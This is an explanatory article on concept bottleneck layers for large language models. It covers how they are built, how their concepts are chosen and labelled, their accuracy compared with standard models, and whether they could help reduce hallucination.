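# Concept layers on large language models: inspecting what a model has learned and reducing hallucination

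## Language models, training and the idea of a concept layer

A concept layer is a small component attached to a large language model. It turns the model's internal state into scores for concepts a person can name, such as state elections or sarcasm, and the model then uses those scores to make its predictions. Researchers build concept layers to inspect what a model has learned in training, and to correct its behaviour by changing a score instead of retraining it. A further question is whether concept layers can reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements.

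Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) developed the idea of a concept layer in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using knee X-rays and photographs of birds, and other groups later applied it to language. It is easier to see what the layer adds by comparison with an ordinary language model, which doesn't have one.

### From text to a hidden state to a next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating this step produces whole paragraphs. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or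 parts of words, but in English most tokens correspond closely to words.

Inside, the work has two stages. The backbone, in current models nearly always a type of neural network called a transformer, reads the text and produces a hidden state *h* at each position: a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, that summarises the word there and its context. The model also stores a list of the same length, *W_y*, for each word *y* in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the word's score, or logit:

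logit of *y* = *h* · *W_y*

A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a toy example, the hidden state has two entries, *h* = (2, 1). If "all" has the list (1, 0.5) and "of" has (−1, 0.5), their logits are 2.5 and −1.5, so "all" is about 55 times as probable as "of".

In this last stage, if *h* is the sum of two pieces, *a* and *b*, then the logit of every word is *a* · *W_y* plus *b* · *W_y*. Someone who could write the hidden state as a sum of named pieces could therefore calculate how much each piece added to each word's score, but the entries of *h* have no names.

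### What training changes, and what a developer sees of it

The numbers in *W* and in the backbone are the model's weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its developer trained it on over 15 trillion tokens. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. In the example above, the loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and calculates how that average would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient). It then shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch.

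Pretraining is the first, long round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a later, usually much shorter round on chosen material, such as instructions paired with good responses.

At the output, the error signal for each word is its predicted probability, with one subtracted if the word came next. When "all" is the right answer, the signal pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.56 and pushes the logit of "the" down with a strength of 0.33. The program passes these numbers backwards through the network to adjust everything else. None of the numbers refers to flowers, arithmetic or courtesy, but models learn about such things because knowing about them helps with prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give a few sentences a model could learn from. "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" contains a fact about categories, and "The square root of 4 is 2" contains a mathematical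 fact. "The professor said that he", repeated often enough, could teach a model to associate professors with men.

A developer watching the run sees a loss curve, which mostly slopes gently down, and scores on whatever tests the team chose to run. Neither would reveal the association between professors and men unless somebody had written a test for it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that the smooth curve is misleading. Abrupt gains in particular abilities happen throughout training, they argue, but the loss hides them because it combines all variation into one number. Their method, POLCA, splits changes in the loss along many directions in the space of weights and groups the training examples whose loss changed together. On synthetic arithmetic and on English text, it recovered groups that matched recognisable skills. In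 this approach, a person names the groups after looking at them.

### Why next-word training produces hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. The same team's preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), notes another common definition, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Combining the two, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. For example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

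The obvious suspect is false text in the training data, and it does contribute. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would hallucinate even after training on a large, finite body of text with no errors in it. Their argument turns the language model into a judge of truth: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability, and as an error otherwise. A model that sorts statements badly in this way must also generate bad ones, at a rate of at least roughly twice its sorting error. (The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for any birthday. The other is small when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, which the pretraining loss encourages.)

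A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, the team showed that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear often in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. *PretrainRL* (2026) also treats the uneven frequency of facts as a primary source of hallucination.

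A model could avoid giving a wrong answer by saying "I don't know", and later training can encourage that. But the usual tests discourage it, because they score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

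A concept layer cannot supply a birthday that the training text never contained. At most, it could expose some sign in the hidden state that the model is guessing. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a sign exists in readable form.

### The concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues began with the example of a radiologist who disagrees with a model that has graded a knee X-ray as severe arthritis. The radiologist wants to know whether the model detected a bone spur and what it would have predicted without one. An ordinary network maps pixels directly to a grade, so the radiologist has no way to ask it either question. In a concept bottleneck model, a first function *g* maps the input *x* to a short list of concept scores, and a second function *f* maps those scores to the answer. The prediction is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the image affects it only through the scores.

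Each step has its own loss. One compares the concept scores with labels that people have supplied, and the other compares the final answer with the true one. The team tried three ways of combining them:

- In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and *g* learns separately.
- In sequential training, *g* comes first and *f* then learns from its predicted scores.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

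They tested these on 36,369 knee X-ray records with 10 clinical concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray grading error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Share of birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

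On X-rays, then, the bottleneck cost nothing in accuracy. On birds it cost between two and seven percentage points.

When the researchers replaced just two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts with their true values, the grading error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This simulated a radiologist's corrections, using true values from the dataset's labels. Changing the model's score for a bone spur shows only how its prediction would change, which may not match what would happen in a knee. Such corrections are also of little use unless training has kept each score matched to its concept. In a joint model with λ set very low, the scores had drifted away from the concepts they were meant to represent, and substituting the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

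In another test of what the models had learned, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, against 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models, because it had relied more on the background. Koh and colleagues warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

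The design is straightforward to apply to text when the task is to pick a label. Tan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, put a layer of concepts such as food, ambiance and service between a language model and its verdict on a restaurant review. Generating free text is harder because the model must choose the next word from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, and no short list of concepts holds enough information to do that. Koh and colleagues had already considered adding a side channel that lets the input reach the answer directly when the concepts are incomplete. They recognized that an edit to one concept may then not have its full effect on the answer, because the side channel may carry the same information. Concept layers for text generation have to deal with this problem, including the one in Sun, Oikarinen and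 colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) and the one that the developer Guide Labs built into its model Steerling-8B.

### Read-outs on the path and beside it

Probes and sparse autoencoders, like concept layers, produce readable scores from a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a finished model to detect, for example, whether the text is about sports. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, which people or other models then try to name. Both normally sit outside the path to the output, so removing them doesn't change the text the model writes. A concept layer sits between the hidden state and the logits, so changing a score changes the prediction.

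The position of the concept layer matters most for editing. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts concepts and answers as two separate outputs, overwriting a concept does not change the answer. They also found that linear probes recovered concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did. On X-rays, probes on the standard model had an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck. On bird images, the error rates were 9% for probes and 3% for the bottleneck. Those were small image models, though, and large language models may well hold more that a probe can find.

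Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues against read-outs beside the path, mainly because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. It also cites work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features. Guide Labs is promoting a rival design, but the basic point about position does not depend on that. The distinction between on and beside the path is also not strict, since a researcher can add a direction found by a probe to the hidden state while the model runs, which puts it on the path for as long as the intervention lasts. Being on the path also does not guarantee that a score's label is accurate, because the score may carry information that its name does not indicate, which researchers call leakage.

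A concept layer's weights are generally learned by gradient-based training, like the rest of the model's weights. Guide Labs trains the backbone and concept layer of Steerling-8B together in this way, though the model learns to fill in blanked-out words, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word. Its loss is the prediction error on those blanks plus weighted extra losses, one of which penalises concept scores that disagree with the labels. With a concept layer, each word's logit becomes a sum of contributions from the concepts, plus a residual for whatever no concept accounts for, and a developer can read each term.

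A concept layer also changes how developers correct faults. In fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of the wanted behaviour, uses gradients to adjust the weights, often billions of them, and then tests what else has changed. With a concept layer, the developer can look for the score that caused the bad output and lower it while the model runs. The weights don't change, and restoring the old score undoes the correction.

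## Choosing and labelling the concepts

Before training a concept layer, a developer needs a list of concepts and some way to tell which of them each training text contains. Koh and colleagues had both because people had already annotated the X-rays and bird photographs. Most text has no such annotations, and language models train on too much of it for people to label by hand.

Researchers have therefore automated the work. One group asked a chatbot for concepts, another searched Wikipedia's categories, and Guide Labs clustered millions of short descriptions of its own training data. The resulting lists range from 100 to more than 33,000 concepts, and each method introduces a different kind of error into the labels.

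### Asking a chatbot for concepts

Sun and colleagues, whose models go by the name CB-LLM, wrote one ChatGPT prompt for each class in a dataset. The prompt for negative Yelp reviews gives four examples, among them "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food", and asks for 100 other features that such reviews often contain. For SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the four examples and 100 requested features for each of two classes make 208 concepts. (The team's text-generating models mostly do without such lists. They use the dataset's classes as the concepts, so the news model has just four: world, sport, business and technology.)

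To label the texts, the team used a sentence embedding model, a network that turns any piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *E* is the embedding model, *c_i* a concept's name and *x* a text, then

score of concept *i* on *x* = *E*(*c_i*) · *E*(*x*)

This takes little compute, because each text and each concept name goes through the embedding model only once. Earlier methods queried a language model about every concept in every text. For DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, that would take over 266 million queries. Sun and colleagues tried these queries with the open model Llama 3 8B, on only 1,000 texts per dataset.

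| Dataset | Concepts | Similarity scoring, all texts | Language-model labelling, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 9 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| AG News | 216 | 15 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 1.6 hours | 8.1 hours |
| DBpedia | 476 | 1.7 hours | 8.8 hours |

At the DBpedia rate, labelling all 560,000 entries with the language model would take about 4,900 hours, or nearly seven months.

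The fast method can give a text a concept label that doesn't apply, because it measures only how similar the text is to the concept. A review that praises low prices, for example, is close in topic to "Overpriced". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) raises the same problem for image models that get their labels from CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. These labels are only as reliable as CLIP's scores, which may not reflect what is in a particular image.

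Sun and colleagues' remedy is a second step, automatic concept correction. ChatGPT produced the concepts class by class, so every concept belongs to a known class, and every training text has a known correct class *y*. The corrected score is:

- the original score, if that score is above zero and concept *i* belongs to class *y*;
- zero otherwise.

One of the Yelp reviews that the team discusses praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. Suppose it were a training text with the label "negative". With invented scores, the correction would work like this:

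| Concept | Class it belongs to | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | negative | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rude staff | negative | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Amazing flavors | positive | 0.40 | 0 |
| Quick and easy setup | positive | −0.05 | 0 |

The correction removes "Amazing flavors", although the customer liked the food. It also keeps a small score for rude staff, whom the customer never mentioned.

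### Does the correction write the answer into the labels?

After the correction, anyone could work out a text's class from its training labels alone, by checking which class's concepts have scores above zero. The concept layer learns to reproduce those scores, so its "Overpriced" score partly reflects whether the review is negative overall.

The model never sees the class of a test text and has to infer it from the words, so the test results aren't fraudulent. The correction raised test accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that it repairs wrong concept scores. But labels that spell out the class should raise accuracy whether or not the concepts got any better. Shuffling each training text's corrected scores among the concepts of its own class could separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed about the same, the individual concepts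 were contributing little.

The trained models' explanations are some evidence on this. For a few random texts, Sun and colleagues list the five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. For a favourable review of a Cirque du Soleil show, these are "Engaging podcasts", "Engaging storytelling", "Quick and easy setup", "Thorough examinations" and "Interactive features". For a text by a customer who has just tried sushi for the first time, they include "Responsive concierge service" and, again, "Engaging podcasts". Any of these might appear in a positive Yelp review, but most have nothing to do with a circus or sushi.

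The DBpedia explanations look more sensible, but DBpedia's classes are topics, so any concept from the right class will sound relevant. For example, an entry on a genus of flowering plants is given the concept "The methods of cultivation and care for the plant", though the entry doesn't mention cultivation.

However, a review's class does not entirely determine which concepts the layer detects. When the researchers switched off "Overpriced" for the lobster review, "Amazing flavors" became the dominant concept and the prediction turned positive. The trained layer had evidently detected the praise, even though the correction removes praise from the labels of negative reviews.

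Researchers have measured a similar effect in models that classify bird photographs. The usual training labels for Koh and colleagues' bird dataset give every photograph of a species the same attributes, whatever the photograph shows. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), those labels agree with annotations of the individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Classifiers trained on the individual annotations identify the species about 37% of the time, while a standard model's concept scores contain enough information to identify it 72% of the time. Most of the difference comes from information about the species that enters the scores in other ways. Even when the researchers restricted a model to small patches of the image, it used the bird's head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail. A CB-LLM score for "Engaging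 podcasts" that rises with any happy review plausibly does so for a similar reason.

### Searching Wikipedia's categories

*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) takes its concepts from the category graph of English Wikipedia, in which broad categories link to narrower ones. Bidusa and Markovitch wanted to avoid relying on an outside language model, whose choices would be as hard to inspect as the model they were trying to explain.

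They don't need labelled texts either. They feed a concept's name, such as "Theatre" (or a definition, or some related texts), into the model under study, take the resulting hidden state and scale it to length one to get a vector, *ĉ*. The concept's score on a text is the dot product of *ĉ* and the text's hidden state.

Wikipedia has far more categories than anyone could read through, and the researchers wanted only 100. They look for categories that tell texts apart. Their measure is the variance of a concept's scores over a sample of texts, meaning the average squared distance from the mean score. Variance gain is the improvement from moving to a narrower category:

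variance gain = variance of the narrower concept − variance of the broader concept

For example, take four reviews, two of plays and two of restaurants, with these invented scores:

| Concept | Play 1 | Play 2 | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Variance | Gain over "Entertainment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | |
| Theatre | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
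| Amusement parks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | −0.0075 |

"Theatre" separates the reviews much better than "Entertainment" does, and "Amusement parks" separates them worse. With an acceptance threshold of zero, the search adds "Theatre" to the list and leaves out "Amusement parks".

The full search starts at the root of the graph by default. At each step it picks the category whose qualifying subcategories have the highest average gain, adds those subcategories to the list and makes them available for further expansion. When no candidates remain, it lowers the threshold and goes over the list again. The threshold can fall below zero, which lets in categories like the earlier example "Amusement parks", in case more useful categories lie beneath them. The search stops at 100 concepts.

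The list of concepts depends on the sample of texts. A general sample gives a general-purpose list, while Yelp reviews give concepts such as "Nightlife", "Pubs" and "Vegetarian cuisine", and news stories give concepts such as "Electoral fraud" and "Ice hockey strategy".

The Yelp list also has stranger entries, such as "Potato museums" and "Entertainment in Chennai", and the news list has both "Sports by decade" and "Sport by decade". The duplicates arise because the method measures each category's variance separately and doesn't penalize choosing two that vary together. A more serious problem is that high variance shows that a direction in the hidden state distinguishes the texts, but not that the category's name describes the distinction. The "Potato museums" score might respond to museums, food, or how formally somebody writes. Bidusa and Markovitch judged the Yelp list to match its domain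 with "minimal noise", but they left a human study outside the scope of their work.

### Labelling a whole pretraining corpus

Neither approach would suit a general-purpose language model, which has no classes to build prompts around and needs far more than 100 concepts. Guide Labs built its concept list for Steerling-8B from the training data itself, using a pipeline called Atlas.

Software split a sample of 6.6 million documents, covering web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, because a label for a whole document tends to describe only its overall subject. Mistral Small 3.1, a mid-sized open language model, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, describing features such as topic, purpose and tone. The developers chose this model over others largely because it kept to the required format, since a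 1% failure rate would have spoiled about 440,000 annotations.

The model wrote roughly 500 million tags, about 14 million of them distinct. Turning these into concepts took several steps, for which Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025), in *Atlas*, give the exact counts:

1. An embedding model (the same one Sun and colleagues used) placed each tag in a space of meanings, and a clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups.
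2. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group belonged together, both near its centre and at its edge. The developers dropped 17,443 groups and kept 62,557.
3. Mistral read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
4. Another program found near-duplicates, and a language model merged them under new names, over two or three rounds.

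This left about 33,600 content concepts. The developers added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for topics relevant to alignment, which brought the total to 33,732.

The sample was a small part of the training data, so Guide Labs trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million labelled chunks to label the rest. It ran the annotator over about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. For content concepts, the annotator compares an embedding of the chunk with an embedding of each concept, so this step also relies heavily on similarity.

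Each of these labels indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which word. A missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent, so a chunk without the label for sarcasm may still be sarcastic. Guide Labs had to design the model's training loss around both limits.

Label quality also drops from stage to stage. A language-model judge rated how well labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts 3.50 and the annotator's predictions 2.94, so the typical label on the training corpus is only moderately present in its chunk. Guide Labs counts any score of 2 or more as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as weakly present or tangentially related. By that lenient standard, 95.5% of chunks in a held-out set had an acceptable average. The judge was the same Mistral model that had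 written the tags and the names, so it could have inflated its scores. It doesn't seem to have done so, since people's ratings on small matched samples from the first two stages were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

### What people made of the labels

Sun and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check their trained concept scores. Each worker saw a concept's name and the five texts that scored highest on it, then rated how well the name matched the texts from 1 to 5. The study covered five concepts per dataset, and three workers answered each question. The CB-LLM concepts averaged 4.12, and the comparison averaged 2.75.

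The two sides tied on film reviews, at 3.47 each, which the average doesn't show. One of the top texts there for "Clever and unexpected humor" was a complaint about a film that treated "knees in the crotch" as funny. The comparison is also unclear. The main text describes a model trained on labels from Llama 3, while the appendix describes a baseline that showed workers randomly chosen texts, which would be much easier to beat. The study also used each dataset's five most strongly activated concepts and showed workers the top five texts for each. Good ratings for those texts are weak evidence about the podcast explanations above, which came from random texts.

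Guide Labs designed its human study to address the worry that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags. The study used lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given concept label. This is measured by lift, a word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency overall. If "ballot" makes up 1% of the words in chunks about elections and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100.

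In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists for 100 concepts, drawn evenly from different branches of knowledge. They made up a name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They rated the lists recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5. Names that other annotators had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers picked them, so the raters did mark down names that were merely plausible.

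This is decent evidence that the naming step works, but the comparison with human names was a little uneven, because the people saw only the word lists while Mistral had read dozens of tags. The study also covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of the library. It didn't test whether the annotator had labelled the chunks correctly, and the main evidence for that is still the judge's score of 2.94. Guide Labs says that particular uses may need further audits of particular concepts.

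### What a fixed list cannot name

Every concept list leaves out whatever its source didn't supply. ChatGPT's concepts for Yelp are features of good or bad reviews, so a feature common in both, such as loud music, doesn't fit the list. Atlas's concepts reflect its corpus, and 38% of them fall under science. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) reports that an improved version of the pipeline produced 16,790 concepts from a collection of educational web pages. One of them, "matter-of-fact", applies to 83.58% of all chunks, so it does very little to distinguish one chunk from another.

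Merging millions of tags into thousands of concepts also loses detail. Monson and colleagues give the example of a passage about the Mesopotamian goddess Inanna, whose brother wants her to marry a god instead of the farmer she prefers. The tag "goddess-suitors" becomes the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", and "character-conflicts" becomes "Interpersonal disputes". These concepts are accurate enough, but a reader couldn't reconstruct the story from them.

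As that example suggests, topic labels record what a text is about, not what it claims, and a longer list of topics wouldn't change that. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would presumably get the same labels, so training on such labels doesn't directly teach a model to tell a true statement from a hallucination.

Some regularities are also hard to think of in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model learned concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters without being explicitly trained to. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that fixed lists of concepts restrict discovery and bias the labels. For images, they replace the list with a written caption and classify the image from the caption alone. A language model already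 works in text, so Guide Labs instead gave Steerling-8B a large set of unlabelled units alongside the named ones.

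## Adding a concept layer to a trained model

Training a large language model is expensive, so most researchers who want a concept layer add it to an existing model. Sun and colleagues put their layer at the end of the model, just before the output, and retrain the backbone along with it. Bidusa and Markovitch put theirs between two inner layers and retrain only the part after it. These choices affect how much researchers can learn about the original model from the scores, and how much of its ability remains.

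### Earlier text classifiers

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest concept bottleneck for text, the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM). GPT-4 reads a text and answers a question about each concept, such as what a product review says about build quality, so the method doesn't use the hidden state. A positive answer scores +1, a negative answer −1 and anything else 0. A linear layer then multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the prediction.

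GPT-4 also proposes the concepts, working from texts that the current model gets wrong. For example, two restaurant reviews might both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars because the menu is limited and the other gives five. A model with only "Food Quality" and "Atmosphere" scores both reviews (+1, +1) and can't distinguish them, so GPT-4 suggests "Menu Variety". The program keeps a new concept if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts, and stops after 30 rounds.

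TBMs averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment classification datasets, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks they averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3%. The largest gap was in detecting fake news, where the TBM scored 75.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 95.0%. The median correlation between GPT-4's concept scores and people's was also low there, at 0.32, compared with 0.81 on restaurant reviews. One problematic concept was "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 tried to score without access to any outside source.

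A TBM is easy to read, but it needs up to 30 GPT-4 queries for every new text and doesn't show how GPT-4 arrived at its answers. Tan and colleagues instead attached a concept layer to the hidden states of smaller models such as BERT.

People had labelled some of the concepts, and ChatGPT supplied more concepts and labels. Because ChatGPT makes mistakes, the team trained on blends of two reviews. A blend that takes 80% of its hidden state from one review and 20% from another combines their concept labels and verdicts in the same proportions. This discourages the model from fitting any single wrong label too closely. The team calls the whole method C3M.

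*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, a short version of the paper, reports that BERT's accuracy on restaurant reviews is 80.5% without a concept layer, 77.4% with one, and 94.4% for the version trained on blends. The last figure may be unreliable, because the table's caption describes the results as "Conceptual" and adapted from the original paper, and it would be surprising for a restricted model to beat the unrestricted one by 14 points.

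Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) later replaced the chatbot with a small language model, which produces the concept labels without human annotation. Their system is also a classifier.

### CB-LLM as a classifier

Sun and colleagues, who presented CB-LLM at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, wanted a concept layer that could learn from hundreds of thousands of texts. Their main backbone for classification is RoBERTa-base, a small transformer that reads a whole text at once. For a film review from SST2, the finished model works as follows:

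1. RoBERTa turns the review into a single hidden state of 768 numbers.
2. The concept layer turns the hidden state into 208 scores, one for each concept.
3. A function called ReLU replaces every negative score with zero.
4. A linear layer turns the remaining scores into a logit for "positive" and a logit for "negative".

Sun and colleagues remove negative scores because their meaning is unclear. A score below zero for "Overpriced" could mean that the reviewer either didn't mention the price or called the place cheap.

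Training has two stages. In the first, the team adjusts the backbone and the concept layer together to maximise

average over texts of sim(concept scores, concept labels)

The labels come from the similarity scoring and correction that the team used on its ChatGPT concepts. The function *sim* cubes the entries of both lists and then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Cubing makes strong scores count for much more than weak ones. For example, a label of 0.45 is 4.5 times as large as one of 0.10, but its cube is about 91 times as large.

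In the second stage, the team trains only the linear layer, whose weights are *W*, to minimise

cross-entropy + λ × (α × sum of |*W*| + (1 − α) × ½ × sum of *W*²)

Cross-entropy is the loss used in next-word training, applied here to the correct class. The other term penalises large weights. With α at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty is on the weights' absolute values. This pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

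The output is easy to break down by concept. Suppose a restaurant review scores 0.5 on "Overpriced" and 0.4 on "Amazing flavors", and the weights from these concepts to "negative" are 4 and −3 (all four numbers are invented). "Overpriced" then adds 2.0 to the logit for "negative" and "Amazing flavors" subtracts 1.2, so a reader can see that the complaint outweighed the praise.

The table shows the share of test texts that each model classified correctly.

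| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, uncorrected labels | 90.12% | 93.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| CB-LLM, corrected labels | 94.07% | 98.06% | 94.53% | 99.28% |
| Concept model with labels from Llama 3 | 92.70% | 95.34% | 89.72% | 98.43% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.62% | 97.78% | 95.08% | 99.17% |

With corrected labels, the concept layer lowers accuracy by about half a point on SST2 and AG News and raises it slightly on the other two datasets. Differences this small can arise by chance. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on AG News five times, and its accuracy averaged 94.84%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Their single run of CB-LLM reached 94.53%, the same as in the original paper.

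Without the correction, CB-LLM's accuracy is 0.9 to 5 points below RoBERTa's. The corrected labels reveal the class, so the near-equal accuracy with the correction is weak evidence that the individual concepts are right.

Sun and colleagues also write that the uncorrected version significantly outperforms the concept model with Llama 3 labels, their stand-in for TBM and C3M. But in their results with RoBERTa as the backbone, the Llama 3 model scores higher on three of the four datasets, even though it had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. The claim holds with GPT-2, an older and weaker model. On this evidence, the raw labels from similarity scoring are no better than a language model's.

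The team also tried a larger backbone, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. On Yelp, the concept version scored 98.60% and the ordinary fine-tuned version 96.29%. However, the much smaller RoBERTa had reached 97.78%, so the ordinary Gemma model was probably not well tuned. On the other three datasets, the two versions were within 0.7 points of each other.

CB-LLM's classifier bases its predictions only on concept scores, but it could spread each decision over too many concepts for an explanation to be short enough to read. Ranjbar and colleagues tested this on AG News by setting the scores that most supported each prediction to zero. This lowered the probability of the predicted class by about 0.31 on average, while removing the same number of random scores lowered it by less than 0.004. This suggests that each prediction depends heavily on a few concepts.

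The first stage of training changes RoBERTa's weights to make it produce the concepts, so a clear "Overpriced" score doesn't show that the original model had already learned the idea. A developer who wants to inspect what an existing model knows needs a method that doesn't change its weights, at least up to the point where the scores are read.

### CB-LLM as a text generator

For writing text, a short list of concepts leaves out too much, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives such omissions as the reason strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy. Sun and colleagues therefore put a second layer beside the concept layer. Its units have no labels, and training can fill them with anything that helps to predict the next token. (Researchers had already used this arrangement for images. Guide Labs describes an earlier version in concept bottleneck generative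 models, from 2024.) At each position in the text, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produces a hidden state, and both layers read it. A final linear layer then combines their outputs:

logit of token *y* = sum of (concept score × its weight for *y*) + sum of (unlabelled unit × its weight for *y*)

The team trains the backbone and all of these layers together. The total loss is

*L* = *L_c* + *L_t* + *L_e* + *L_d* + λ*R*(*W*)

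- *L_c* is the concept loss, which is high when the concept scores point to the wrong label.
- *L_t* is the ordinary next-token loss.
- *L_e* and *L_d* belong to an additional procedure that discourages the unlabelled layer from carrying information about the concepts.
- *R*(*W*) is the same penalty as in the classifier, applied to the weights that run from concepts to tokens.

The concept loss depends on how the correct label's score compares with the other scores. Suppose a sports story gets scores of 1 for "world", 5 for "sport", and 0 for "business" and "technology". Softmax gives "sport" a probability of 0.97, and the loss is 0.03. If all four scores were zero, each label would get a probability of 0.25 and the loss would be 1.39.

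The model computes scores at every position, so a user can watch them change from word to word. In one of the team's examples, the sentiment score is neutral at "zero" and becomes strongly positive at "zero complaints".

Sun and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the four datasets, using 100,000 texts from each of the three larger ones. They compared each model with a Llama 3 they had fine-tuned without a concept layer.

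| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Accuracy of concept scores, CB-LLM | 96.38% | 98.55% | 94.39% | 99.24% |
| Accuracy of Llama 3 fine-tuned to classify | 96.92% | 98.51% | 94.93% | 99.19% |
| Perplexity of CB-LLM's text | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |
| Perplexity of fine-tuned Llama 3's text | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |

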